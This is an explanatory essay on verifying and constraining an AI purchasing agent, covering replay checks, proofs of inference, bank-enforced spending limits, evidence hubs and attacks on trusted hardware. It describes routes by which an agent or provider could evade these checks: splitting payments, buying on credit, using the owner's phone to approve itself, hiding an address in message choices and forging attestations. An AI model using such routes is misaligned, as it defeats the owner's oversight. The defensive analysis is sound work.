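
$$(1-p)^n$$

A large $p$ makes a clean result unlikely. The verifier picks a small probability $\alpha$ and rules out every value of $p$ that would give a clean result less often than that. The largest value left is the one for which $(1-p)^n = \alpha$, so

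$$p \le \epsilon = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

Zhou calls this the Bounded Divergence Theorem. At 95% confidence ($\alpha = 0.05$), 59 clean checks give a bound of about 5%, and 100 give about 3%. The bound at this confidence level is roughly $3/n$ for $n$ clean checks. Zhou's table uses the stricter $\alpha = 0.01$, for which 100 checks give 4.5%.

With 3,000 orders a year, a 5% bound still allows 150 of them to come from another model, and a 3% bound allows about 90. The method can catch a provider that cuts costs by using another model for a large part of its traffic, but a random sample can easily miss a few orders chosen for substitution. If three orders came from another model, the shop would need to replay about 1,900 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

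The calculation assumes the verifier picks the requests at random after the outputs are fixed. If the software company knows the shop checks orders on Mondays, it can use the right model only on Mondays. To prevent this, the company could publish the root of its log each night, and the shop could then choose which entries to replay. A separate set of test prompts is weaker evidence, since the company may recognise them and treat them differently.

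It also assumes that the test catches every deviation that matters. If it catches only half of the altered outputs, 59 clean checks put the upper bound on their share at about 10% instead of 5%. Similarity scores are especially bad at catching small changes with large effects. If one digit changes in a 500-character order, turning 480 into 980, the CharMatch is still 0.998, which passes even the threshold for code. For orders, the verifier should compare the supplier, item, quantity and amount separately.

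A strict test can fail honest operators. If an honest replay fails 1% of the time, about 45% of honest operators will have at least one failure in 59 checks. The verifier then needs to investigate failures or allow for a few of them, and the simple formula no longer applies.

An output that can't be replayed weakens the checks on every later step, as a missing log record does. If nobody can replay the stock-checking agent's outputs, a perfect replay of the purchasing agent shows only that its model responded correctly to a stock report that may be false.

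Replaying everything roughly doubles the computing required and shows the verifier the agent's inputs, which here include customers' addresses. Zhou offers a zero-knowledge proof that two hidden texts are similar enough. Producing it takes about 0.17 seconds for 1,024 characters. The proof doesn't show that the declared model wrote the second text, so the shop would have to trust whoever ran the replay.

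### Narrowing a dispute to one step

If the software company and the shop's auditor both rerun a request and get different results, a judge needs some way to decide between them. Rerunning the whole computation may be too expensive, especially if the judge is a program on a blockchain. Allen and colleagues describe protocols that leave the judge with a single step to check:

1. The company puts down a deposit and publishes its result, with a commitment to the state of the computation after every step.
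2. For a limited time, anyone with the same input can put down a deposit and submit a different result.
3. The judge asks both sides for the state at the halfway point. If they agree, the error must be in the second half, and if they disagree, it must be in the first.
4. The judge keeps halving the disputed part until both sides agree on the state before one step but not on the state after it.
5. The judge runs that step. The side that got it wrong loses its deposit.

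In an eight-step computation, the judge might find that the two sides agree on the state after step 4, then that they disagree after step 6, then that they agree after step 5. The judge then runs only step 6. A computation with a million steps takes about 20 rounds. The commitments stop either side from changing its earlier states to suit the judge's questions.

Blockchain systems such as Arbitrum and Optimism already use this method for ordinary programs, which give exactly the same result on every correct run. But correct runs of an AI model can differ because different GPUs round differently. Two honest parties might disagree after the first large multiplication, and the judge would punish one of them. Verde, another dispute protocol, avoids this by using RepOps to make every run identical. Its judge still has to be able to do large matrix multiplications, so a program on a blockchain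 is unsuitable as the judge.

TAO, as Allen and colleagues describe it, allows honest results to differ, so both sides can use their normal GPUs. The provider commits to the weights, a graph of the model's operations and a tolerance for each operation. The tolerances come partly from the mathematics of rounding and partly from measurements on different hardware. If someone disputes a result, the protocol narrows the disagreement to one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. It then either checks the difference against the theoretical limits on rounding error or has a committee rerun the operation and compare the difference with the measured tolerances.

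A tolerance also gives a dishonest provider some room to manipulate the output. If two possible tokens are nearly tied, a deviation small enough to pass as rounding might change which one the model selects.

Dispute protocols only work if somebody checks the output. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for two servers that both run the model, and assumes that at least one of them is honest. To use it, the purchasing agent would need a second company that had the weights, the prompt and the shop's order records, and that company would need time to object before the payment became final. If the model were secret, only the provider could do this checking.

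### Proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof of inference removes the need for a second run. Inference is the process of running a trained model on an input, and the provider proves that it ran a particular set of weights. The procedure has four parts:

- **Commit.** The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, once for each version of the model.
- **Translate.** It expresses the model's computation as a long list of equations. If a neuron multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results, the equation is $y - w_1x_1 - w_2x_2 = 0$. Functions that don't reduce to additions and multiplications, such as exponentials, become lookups in a public table.
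- **Prove.** After running the model, it produces a short proof that it knows weights which match the commitment and satisfy all the equations for this input and output.
- **Verify.** The shop checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the output. It doesn't need the weights.

These systems usually replace floating-point numbers with whole numbers or fixed-point ones, because the equations can't easily express rounding. The computation is then exact, but the proof covers a slightly different version of the model, whose outputs may differ from the original's. The provider should therefore send the customer the output it has proved.

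The prover has to do a lot of cryptographic work for every elementary step. According to Anchuri and colleagues, proving a computation therefore typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as running it. They report that zkLLM, a 2024 system for language models, takes around 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with up to 13 billion parameters.

### Checking a few paths instead

Anchuri and colleagues propose a protocol that cuts the proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a small part of the computation. The provider runs the model and commits to its trace, the list of every neuron's value. The verifier then picks a random neuron in the output layer and asks for its value, the values of the neurons that feed into it, and the weights between them. If the neuron's value was calculated correctly from those inputs and weights, the verifier moves to one of the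 earlier neurons at random and repeats the check, until it reaches the input.

The check follows a whole path because a different model's values tended to go wrong only in the later layers. The first idea was to check single neurons at random, but a check in an early layer would usually have passed the wrong model.

This is much weaker evidence than a full proof. The formal guarantee, called other-model soundness, covers a provider that runs a different model and submits that model's trace. It applies only when the two models' outputs differ substantially, so it may not cover a lightly quantized copy. The chance of missing a substitute is at most the chance that models with different outputs have similar traces plus the chance that the sampled path misses a difference between the traces.

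A provider could instead invent a trace. In experiments on image classifiers and Llama 2 7B, the check withstood several such attempts, including one that swapped scores in the genuine model's output. But Anchuri and colleagues expect that more sophisticated changes to a language model's output could have a very low chance of detection, and leave the problem open. The verifier also sees some of the weights and internal values, so the protocol isn't zero-knowledge.

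A modest chance of detection may be enough to catch a provider that routinely switches to a cheaper model. If each check had a 10% chance of catching the switch, 50 independent checks would have a 99.5% chance of catching it at least once. But a 10% chance gives little protection to a shop worried about a single fraudulent order.

### Larger models and longer requests

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) keeps the full proof but divides it into a separate proof for each layer of the model. A chain of hashes shows that each layer's output was the next layer's input. Different machines can then prove different layers at the same time. The provider still sees the customer's prompt, but an auditor can check the proofs without seeing the weights.

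The measured proofs are for very small models. On an ordinary processor, proving one complete layer took 94 seconds at a width of 128, where width is the number of values that represent each token. At a width of 256, the proof ran out of memory. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, has 124 million parameters and a width of 768. Wang projects that proving its twelve layers one after another would take about 14 minutes on one GPU, or about 2 minutes with twelve GPUs.

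*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof time of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters on one NVIDIA A100 GPU. This figure is the sum of separate timings of the main operations on artificial data of the right size, not a measurement of one complete proof. Committing to the weights takes roughly another half hour for a model of this size, but the provider does it only once for each version.

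| System | Largest model | Proving time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | About 15 minutes | Reported for a proof of inference |
| Sampled paths | Llama 2, 7 billion | Milliseconds | Checks a small part of the computation |
| NanoZK | GPT-2, 124 million | About 14 minutes | Projection from smaller proofs |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds | Sum of separately timed operations |

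These times are hard to compare because the hardware and tasks differ. None of the systems in the table goes beyond 13 billion parameters, about a thirtieth the size of the 405-billion-parameter model that Cai and colleagues give as an example of one worth substituting.

Proofs take longer for long inputs. The 131 seconds is for 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, but the purchasing agent reads a day's order records. Part of the computation compares every token with every other, so a request 16 times as long needs 256 times as many comparisons. In Liang and colleagues' tests on smaller models, one operation on these comparisons already took more than half of the proving time.

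### What the shop learns about its agent

A commitment alone doesn't reveal which model it belongs to. A provider could commit to a cheap model from the start, offer it under the name of an expensive one, and give a valid proof for every answer. If the expensive model's weights are public, anyone can compute their commitment and compare it with the provider's. If they are secret, the proofs show only that the provider used the same weights each time.

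Liang and colleagues designed their system to attach a test result to such a commitment, much as Schnabl and colleagues do with trusted hardware. The auditor chooses the test texts only after the provider has committed to the weights, instead of encrypting the texts. The provider then proves the committed model's score. The test could measure, for example, general ability or how strongly the model favours refusing harmful requests. If each later answer also came with a proof, customers would know that the tested model wrote it.

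None of these checks would show that the agent followed rule A tonight. If the software company deletes the 500-euro limit from the system prompt, the declared model can order pans for 800 euros without approval, and a replay or proof will confirm that the model produced that order. If the company has committed to the prompt, the shop can check that the limit was there, but the model may have ignored it. The proof also covers only the model's text, so it would not reveal whether the software that turns the text into a payment changed the amount or sent the order twice.

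The same applies to rule B. If the declared model writes to a supplier about "the yellow house opposite the station", an honest replay may well produce the same sentence, in which case the check will pass.

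## Enforcing a rule at the point where the action takes effect

Replays and proofs of inference examine how the agent produced an order. The shop could instead have its bank enforce rule A by refusing any payment above 500 euros that lacks the owner's approval. The shop would then no longer need to know which model wrote the order or whether the system prompt still contained the limit. Even if the software company deleted all its guardrails, the bank would still refuse an unapproved 800-euro payment.

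When the bank enforces the rule, the evidence also comes earlier, because it has to arrive with the payment or the bank won't pay. A log entry often reaches the shop after the order, when the shop can only complain.

### A payment account that applies rule A

The shop's owner sets the rule with the bank and registers a public key. The matching private key stays on the owner's phone. The software company gets an access key that can submit payments but can't change the rule. On 14 June, the agent tries to pay 800 euros for pans:

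1. The agent submits the payment. The bank sees an amount above 500 euros and no approval, so it refuses. Its reply contains a nonce and states what is missing.
2. The agent passes the request to the owner's phone, which displays the amount and the payee.
3. The owner agrees, and the phone signs the details:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{owner}}(\text{account},\ \text{payee},\ 800\ \text{euros},\ \text{nonce},\ \text{expiry})$$

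4. The agent submits the payment again, this time with $\sigma$.
5. The bank checks the signature against the owner's public key and compares the signed details with the payment. If the approval is still in date and the nonce is unused, the bank marks the nonce as used and pays.

The agent carries the approval but can't write one, because it doesn't have the owner's key.

| What the agent or the company might try | What happens |
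|---|---|
| Raise the amount to 1,800 euros after the owner signs | The bank refuses, because the signed amount is 800 |
| Send the 800 euros to a different account | The bank refuses, because the payee doesn't match |
| Submit the same approval again in July | The bank refuses, because the approval has expired and its nonce is used |
| Submit the same approval twice within a second | The bank pays once, provided it checks and marks the nonce in a single step |
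| Pay 480 euros and then 320 | Both payments go through without approval |
| Give the owner a false reason for buying pans | The bank pays, because the approval is genuine |

The time limit on an approval can start when the owner signs it. The agent works at night and the owner reads messages at breakfast, so the owner would miss a five-minute limit that started with the request. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* warns that authority valid when granted may no longer be valid when the agent acts, so the approval should still expire soon after it is signed. The request can wait all night, and a signed approval that lasts ten minutes gives software plenty of time to submit it.

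Several people have proposed standard formats for these messages. The individual IETF draft *Evidence Challenge* (2026) covers the bank's reply in step 1, which it describes as "a refusal with information". The reply doesn't reserve anything or guarantee that the payment will go through. When the missing evidence arrives, the bank judges the request again under its current rules, so it can still refuse if the owner has blocked that supplier in the meantime.

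*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes that the approver use a key to sign a hash of the exact action, a nonce, a validity window and the intended audience. If the shop has accounts at two banks and the approval names no audience, the agent might use it at both, because each bank knows only which nonces it has accepted itself. The receipt also records that the approval has been used. This too is an individual draft, not a standard, and it comes from a company that develops the protocol.

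### Small payments that add up

To stop the agent from splitting an order, the bank has to remember earlier payments. Let $S$ be the total that the agent has spent without approval in the past 24 hours. The bank lets a new payment $a$ through without approval only if

$$S + a \le 500$$

The first 480-euro order passes. The second would bring the total to 960 euros, so it needs the owner's signature. A rolling 24-hour window works better than a calendar day, which would let the agent spend 500 euros at 23:55 and another 500 at 00:05. The bank also has to handle payments one at a time. Otherwise, it might check two that arrive together against $S = 0$ and approve both.

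Even this limit allows spending of 182,500 euros a year without approval. The owner might therefore add a monthly limit or a list of permitted suppliers, both of which a bank can check as easily as the amount.

Stricter limits mean more requests for approval, and people stop reading them. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that Ryan Galluzzo of NIST warned about this problem, which he called consent exhaustion. The shop's agent places 3,000 orders a year, or about eight a night. If most of them need a signature, the owner will probably end up tapping "approve" without reading them. The bank will then have valid signatures that show only that somebody used the owner's phone.

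### Mandates and smart contracts

A signed mandate reduces the number of interruptions. The owner signs one permission in advance, such as "up to 900 euros to this pan supplier before 30 June", and the bank subtracts each payment from what remains. The owner no longer gets to see each order first. IETF's *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), a draft from February, defines fields for a digital token that could carry such a permission. The fields include the operation the agent proposed, the operation the person authorised, the link between agent and user, and evidence of what the user wanted.

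A supplier could also check the mandate before shipping, to confirm that a person approved the order. But the supplier would then learn that the shop is willing to pay 900 euros, so the shop may prefer to show the mandate only to its bank.

A login does not replace a mandate. According to Biometric Update, the chief technology officer of iProov, which sells identity checks, is concerned about agents that can present a valid passkey (a cryptographic replacement for a password) when nobody has verified the specific intent behind the action. The passkey would let the purchasing agent into the account but would not show whether the user had authorized it to buy pans. The evidence that a bank or merchant should demand is also unsettled. NIST asked for comments on agent identity in February 2026, received around 650 emailed responses, and was still working out baseline requirements when Galluzzo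 spoke. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer on another panel, said that protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations.

A smart contract can apply the same limit without a bank. It is a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it only under the conditions in its code. The shop could put its purchasing budget into a contract that pays up to 500 euros a day to listed suppliers and requires the owner's signature for anything more. The computers that maintain the blockchain all run the same code and reject any transfer that breaks the conditions. A supplier can read the code and confirm that the limit applies, which it can't do with a rule inside a bank, but anyone else can also see what the limit is.

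Anyone who can change the contract's code can change the limit. Some contracts have an administrator key for repairs, and if the software company holds it, the company controls rule A again. The shop can keep the key itself, or choose a contract in which changes take effect only after a week, which gives it time to notice them and withdraw its money. The contract also can't look up prices outside the blockchain. Unless it holds a currency tied to the euro, it needs someone to supply an exchange rate, and a false rate would raise or lower the limit.

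Banks have equivalents of the administrator key. An employee may be able to override a block, and a helpline may replace the owner's registered key after a caller answers a few personal questions. An agent with access to the shop's email might find the answers there.

### Evidence from several institutions

Rule A depends on one fact, whether the owner approved. Other actions depend on several facts that different organisations hold. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, gives the example of a prescription for a controlled drug. The prescription requires a patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a separate authority, but nobody monitors the doctor's reasoning.

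Salfeld-Nebgen turns this into a procedure for agents. The agent has no power to carry out certain high-risk actions. It declares what it wants to do to a program called the hub, which returns a random identifier for that request and a list of the evidence required. The agent then visits each source of evidence, which the paper calls an oracle. Each oracle checks one fact and signs the result together with the identifier and an expiry time. The agent brings the signed statements back, and the hub works through them:

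- It verifies each signature with a public key that the oracle registered beforehand.
- It confirms that every statement carries the identifier of this request, which rules out statements that the agent collected for another one.
- It rejects anything that has expired.
- It confirms that no required statement is missing.
- It applies a fixed policy to the facts in the statements, and refuses unless the policy permits the action.

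In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to release new software to the public. The automated test system, the code review system and a security scanner act as oracles. The policy requires that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, that two people approved the change and left no comments unresolved, and that the scanner found no serious vulnerabilities. If all these conditions are met, the hub either releases the software itself or gives the agent a signed token for that one action. It also issues a receipt that a later action can require as evidence.

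The hub keeps the statements in a tamper-evident log. Because the policy always gives the same result for the same facts, an outsider can recheck any decision. Salfeld-Nebgen has published a working prototype but reports no timings or attack tests.

The paper describes several limits of the hub. The hub verifies that an oracle signed a statement, not that the statement is true, so a hacked oracle or a stolen key defeats the check for that fact. A licence can lapse between the check and the action, and the expiry time shortens that gap but doesn't close it. Someone still has to decide which actions need evidence and write a sensible policy. Collecting several signatures also takes time, so the method is poorly suited to routine work.

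Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges another limit, which matters more for agents that have bad aims or that an attacker has taken over. The hub has no information about why an agent requests an action, so an agent can break a harmful plan into steps that each satisfy the policy, much as a doctor can complete every form for a prescription that serves an illegitimate purpose.

It also matters who runs the hub. The oracles are independent, but the hub holds the power to act and the list of registered keys. If the software company ran the hub, it could register a false oracle or skip the checks, and the shop would have to find this in the log afterwards. The bank could run the hub instead. Alternatively, the agent could give the bank the original signed statements with the hub's decision, so the bank could check them before it paid.

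### Proving a fact without revealing the number

An agent may have to show another party that it meets a condition without revealing the underlying data. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a gateway for this, using a trading desk as an example. One agent prepares an order for a client, and a second must confirm that the order is within the client's limit. Normally the first agent sends the amount or just writes that it has checked. With the gateway, it sends a zero-knowledge proof of a predicate (a condition that is either true or false), and the second agent learns only that the condition holds.

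The limit, called the cap, is public. The prover commits to the secret amount $v$ with a random value $r$:

$$C_v = vG + rH$$

Here $G$ and $H$ are fixed public points on an elliptic curve. These commitments can be added and subtracted, so the gateway can calculate

$$C_d = \text{cap} \cdot G - C_v$$

and obtain a commitment to $d = \text{cap} - v$ without learning $v$. The prover then shows that $v$ and $d$ both lie between 0 and $2^{32} - 1$.

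With a cap of 500 euros, or 50,000 cents, an order for 480 euros gives $v = 48{,}000$ and $d = 2{,}000$, which are both in range. An order for 800 euros gives $d = -30{,}000$. Because the arithmetic wraps around at a very large number, $-30{,}000$ becomes a number far above $2^{32}$, and the prover can't produce a valid proof. The range check on $v$ rejects negative amounts. Without it, an order for minus 300 euros would pass, because it gives $d = 80{,}000$, which is in range.

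The proof is tied to a nonce, the two agents and the order, so nobody can reuse it for another order. A separate team signs the cap, because an agent that could set its own cap would set it high.

In Gopalakrishna's detailed results, a 32-bit proof for a single range check took 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1.0 millisecond to verify on one virtual processor, and its size was 608 bytes. Comparing a value with a cap needs two range checks, so the complete proof may take about twice as long. That would still be quick enough to attach a proof to every order, whereas proving a whole model's inference takes minutes. The only complete run of the trading example timed in the paper took about 1.5 seconds, using a slower engine written to be easy to audit.

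In the tests, the gateway rejected altered proofs, proofs reused from another request, and caps without the right signature. It also rejected 2,000 random forgery attempts, which Gopalakrishna describes as a sanity check, since the security depends on the mathematics.

An earlier paper, *The Aegis Protocol* (Adapala and Alugubelly, 2025), proposed similar proofs that agents comply with a policy, but didn't run them. It reported a median proving time of 2.79 seconds from a simulation of up to 1,000 agents. Adapala and Alugubelly had trouble building the cryptographic libraries, so they drew each proving time at random from a log-normal distribution with $\mu = 1.025$. The median of such a distribution is $e^{\mu}$, which is about 2.79 here, so the reported median follows from their choice of $\mu$ and can't show whether Gopalakrishna's proofs are faster. None of the 20,000 simulated attacks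 succeeded, but the simulated attackers never changed their approach in response to the defence.

The kitchenware shop has the reverse of the trading desk's problem, because the pan supplier knows the order amount and the shop wants to hide its limit. The same arithmetic works if the shop commits to the limit instead, since anyone can subtract a public amount from that commitment. Gopalakrishna's gateway doesn't offer this. Even if it did, a determined supplier could narrow down the limit by quoting different prices and seeing which orders come with a proof.

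### Where the number came from

A dishonest agent could order pans for 800 euros, commit to 480 and give a valid proof that 480 is below 500. The proof doesn't show that the committed value matches the real order, a problem Gopalakrishna calls the source-integrity gap.

The bank would notice a false amount because it moves the money. The proof is most useful to a party that can't see the number, but that party also can't tell if the number is false. For example, the supplier may want to know that the shop has at least 800 euros in its account before setting the pans aside. If the agent chooses the balance it commits to, the proof is worthless to the supplier because the agent could commit to a false balance.

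The data source, here the bank, can close much of the gap. Gopalakrishna prefers that the bank produce the proof itself, next to its own records, and sign the commitment. Alternatively, the bank could give the agent the balance with a signature that ties it to the commitment, which requires fewer changes at the bank but lets the agent see the balance. In both cases the supplier has to recognise the bank's key, and the shop could still spend the money an hour later.

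If the source won't do either, a program in a trusted execution environment could fetch the number. Gopalakrishna's construction puts a hash of the commitment, the predicate, the nonce and the order reference into the attestation, and a hash of the attestation into the proof, so neither works without the other. So far he has tested this only with a mock attestation authority whose secret anyone can derive, so the tests show that the software components work together, but not that they are secure. With real hardware, a verifier would learn which program made the commitment but not what data the program received. The program would need its own encrypted connection to the bank, ending inside the protected memory, so that the machine's owner couldn't substitute another balance.

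The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a new British research centre, is working on this problem. It announced its launch on 9 November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, a UK government research agency. It plans to develop attestations that bind data to their sources, and proofs that combine them without disclosing confidential records. In its example, a supplier's agent makes claims about production, emissions and finances to a manufacturer it has never dealt with. CCTI hypothesises that such proofs would let agents reach agreements they otherwise couldn't, but it has yet to publish results. Even a proof that perfectly linked a claim to the supplier's emissions records wouldn't show that someone had read the meter correctly.

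### Looking for another way to spend

All of these checks fail if the agent can act without passing through them. Gopalakrishna writes that the system must refuse any governed action that lacks a proof, because a proof can't constrain a service that remains reachable without one.

For rule A, the shop has to find every way in which the agent could spend its money:

| Route around the bank's check | What the shop can do |
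|---|---|
| A company card saved on a supplier's website | Remove the card, or have its issuer apply the same limit |
| A direct debit, which lets the supplier collect the money | Have the bank ask the owner before it accepts a new one |
| A second account or an online wallet | Keep the agent's access to one account |
| The owner's own banking login | Never give it to the agent, and keep the signing key on a separate device |
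| Buying on credit | Tell suppliers that orders above 500 euros need a signed approval |

An agent with its owner's login is a realistic danger. NIST reported in August that people were sharing too many of their credentials with their agents, according to Biometric Update. An agent that controls the phone its owner uses to sign can approve its own payments.

Buying on credit is the easiest route to miss. Suppose the agent orders pans for 800 euros, and the supplier ships them with an invoice due in 30 days. The bank sees nothing until the shop tries to pay, and by then the shop may owe the money even if the bank blocks the payment. If rule A covers spending, not just payments, the supplier needs a check too. Its software could refuse any large order that lacks the owner's signature. Suppliers have some reason to cooperate, since they might not be paid for an order the shop never authorised.

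The shop should also test the routes instead of relying on a description of them. Gopalakrishna checked the prototype's network isolation by observing it rather than by reading the configuration files. Anthropic and its testing partner wrongly believed that their test machines had no internet access. The owner can try a 501-euro payment through each route and see whether it fails.

The list of routes may never be quite complete, but it is short, and the owner can keep it that way. Money leaves an account only when the bank changes its own records. A new route usually needs a new card, account or supplier agreement, and the owner can insist on setting these up personally.

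### Why rule B has no equivalent of the bank

Customer addresses aren't held in one account. When one leaks, the shop still has its copy, so nothing appears to be missing. Blocking every route an address could leave by would also stop the agent from ordering anything.

One of the routes is the connection between the agent and its model. In *Attestation is All You Need*, a study of agents on shared supercomputers, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent under an attacker's influence could send data out through its ordinary requests to the model provider. The traffic is encrypted, the network permits it and the agent can't work without it. The purchasing agent sends order records to its model every night, so the addresses in them already reach another company. Rule B, read strictly, forbids this, so the shop would have to make an exception for the model provider or use a model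 on its own machine.

The software company could send everything else through one gateway that an outsider runs. That would give rule B a single enforcement point, but the gateway would still have to recognise paraphrases such as "the yellow house opposite the station". Gopalakrishna notes that such judgements don't reduce to arithmetic. The system can record a language model's verdict on a message but can't prove that the verdict was right.

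Labels move the judgement to an earlier stage. In an example from Adapala and Alugubelly, each piece of data has a classification from 1 to 4, and an agent proves that its clearance is at least as high. The proof is simple because it only involves a subtraction. But if somebody has labelled the delivery notes as harmless, or the agent has rewritten an address in its own words and the new text has no label, the agent can still send the address out with a valid proof.

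Limits on behaviour catch some leaks. The system that Li and colleagues built monitors which files an agent opens, which network addresses it contacts and how much data it sends. It also compares agents with one another, because one may leave data in a shared folder for another to send. In one of their experiments, fixed limits caught 75% of the attacks, and adding known attack patterns raised this to 100% for attacks that produce recognisable patterns. A cap on outgoing data would help the shop if somebody tried to take its whole customer list, since twenty thousand addresses of 50 characters come to about a megabyte. It would be little help against the leak of a single address, which is shorter than most email signatures.

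A message can convey an address without containing it. Fifteen yes-or-no choices can single out one household among 30,000, and an agent that writes to suppliers every night makes far more choices than that. No gateway could block all of these choices and still let the messages through.

The shop has much better control over what the agent reads. To restock, the agent needs to know that the shop sold twelve pans on Tuesday, but it doesn't need the buyers' addresses. The shop's database can be the enforcement point and return only products, quantities and dates. If a supplier has to deliver straight to a customer, the agent can pass on a reference number, and the delivery company can look up the address under its own contract with the shop. This works as long as the agent can't reach the original records by another route and the columns it can read contain no addresses. A customer may have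 typed "leave it at the yellow house opposite the station" into the notes, so the shop has to withhold the notes as well.

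## What each method requires the verifier to trust

If the shop's bank enforces rule A, the shop no longer has to trust the software company to respect the spending limit, but it has to trust the bank. The other methods also replace trust in one thing with trust in another.

| Method | Who must be honest | What must be unbroken | What the verifier needs | If this fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator guardrail | The operator and everyone who can change its settings | The guardrail and the operator's access controls | Only the operator's word | The guardrail is off and outsiders don't notice |
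| Human audit | The auditor, and the staff who supply the records | The auditor's independence | The report, and a reason to trust its author | A false all-clear stands until the next audit or incident |
| Signed log | Whoever writes the entries, and enough of the witnesses | The hash function and the signing keys | The signer's public key, an earlier root, and outside records to compare | False entries have valid signatures, or people see inconsistent logs |
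| TEE attestation | The chip maker, the machine's host and the code's reviewers | The chip's signing key, firmware and memory protection | The maker's root key, the expected measurement and a nonce | A forged document passes every check |
| Replay check | Whoever supplies the recorded input and whoever reruns it | The random choice of requests and the comparison test | The weights, the full input and the settings | A substitute model passes, or an honest operator fails |
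| Zero-knowledge proof | Whoever wrote the statement, supplied the data and, in some systems, ran the setup | The mathematics and the proof software | The statement, the commitment and the verification key | A false claim comes with a valid proof |
| Outside enforcement | The enforcer, such as the bank | The enforcer's systems, the owner's signing key and the block on other routes | Control over the rule | The forbidden action takes effect |

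The shop would notice some of these failures much sooner than others. If the bank wrongly pays 800 euros, the payment appears on the shop's statement, but a forged attestation looks just like a genuine one.

The table also leaves few options for a customer whose provider keeps its model secret. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving which model answered a request, rejects signed receipts, replays and disputes between several companies for this case, which leaves trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs. *ZK-SR117* (2026) compares these two for a bank that has to show an examiner that its lending is fair. With trusted hardware, the examiner has to trust the bank and also the hardware vendor's supply chain and attestation service.

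### The assumptions behind an attestation

Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that a TEE separates the company that runs the chip, the company that secures it and whoever controls the data. For a firm that rents a cloud server, these might be Microsoft, Intel and the firm itself. The shop is one step further away because it deals only with the software company. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues point out in *Proof of Cloud* (2025) that customers in this position have no cryptographic way to confirm which data centre a service runs in, or whether it runs in one at all.

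An attestation for the spending check is good evidence only if all of the following are true:

- The chip maker protects its root key and issues certificates only for genuine chips.
- The maker's firmware has no flaw that exposes a chip's own signing key.
- The company that hosts the machine doesn't tamper with it.
- The software underneath the spending check is what reviewers think it is. Some clouds add a layer of their own there, and Rezabek and colleagues mention that Microsoft Azure's was not always open source.
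- Nobody has extracted the signing key of any other chip that the shop would accept. The certificate shows that a genuine chip signed the document, but not who owns the chip, so one stolen key could support false claims about anybody's agent.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that break these assumptions. All three require physical access to the server so that the attacker can install a device between the processor and its memory.

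WireTap, an attack developed at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted the keys that sign attestations for Intel's SGX, a type of TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the researchers said this allows any hacker to "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running the code unprotected.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, let the attacker read and change data in SGX's protected memory. It also worked against SEV, AMD's equivalent for virtual machines. The custom hardware cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven.

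WireTap and Battering RAM used servers with DDR4 memory. The WireTap team then extended its work to the newer DDR5 memory in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment needed for this work at around 170,000 dollars. The team built its own for under 1,000 dollars, and says a hobbyist could do the same with second-hand parts and simple tools.

Researchers took a signing key from an Intel server with the status "UpToDate", meaning that Intel's attestation system treated it as fully trusted. The key let them sign attestations for any program on any computer, without a TEE. They also passed NVIDIA's check while running GPU workloads unprotected, by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. On AMD's newest server chips, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

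These attacks also worked on systems in use. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain ecosystem, uses Intel's TDX and processes millions of dollars a month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could steal BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

### Why the manufacturers plan no fix

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption doesn't protect against physical attacks of this kind, as it had stated in a 2021 publication. It therefore didn't plan to list them in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel maintained that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope.

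A software update could not fix the problem, which Chuang and colleagues trace to the way server chips encrypt memory. The earlier version of SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 MB, and Intel weakened the encryption to reach 1 TB. Intel told the researchers that no update can change the encryption engine in existing processors. Recent chips have an optional integrity setting, which Intel says gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

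The manufacturers' position makes sense for the customers they had in mind, firms that rent servers in guarded data centres and worry mostly about software attacks by hackers or the cloud's administrators. But Chuang and colleagues found many applications that use TEEs specifically to avoid trusting the operator, who has physical possession of the machine.

### An operator that owns the server

Suppose the software company runs the purchasing agent with the published spending check on an Intel server in its own office, and after a while opens the server and extracts the signing key. It can then run the agent on an ordinary computer without the spending check. When the agent orders pans for 800 euros without approval, the company signs a document containing the published program's measurement, the hash of the order and the shop's nonce. The document passes all the shop's checks. The nonce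 doesn't help, because the company isn't reusing an old document.

The shop wants evidence because it doesn't trust the software company, but the company has physical access to the server. An attestation from this server still protects against an employee who carelessly removes the spending check, or an intruder who gets in over the internet and can't break the TEE, but it gives much less protection against the company's management. Few companies would physically attack the server over frying pans, but an operator whose agent handles millions of euros would have a reason to, and equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars would not deter it.

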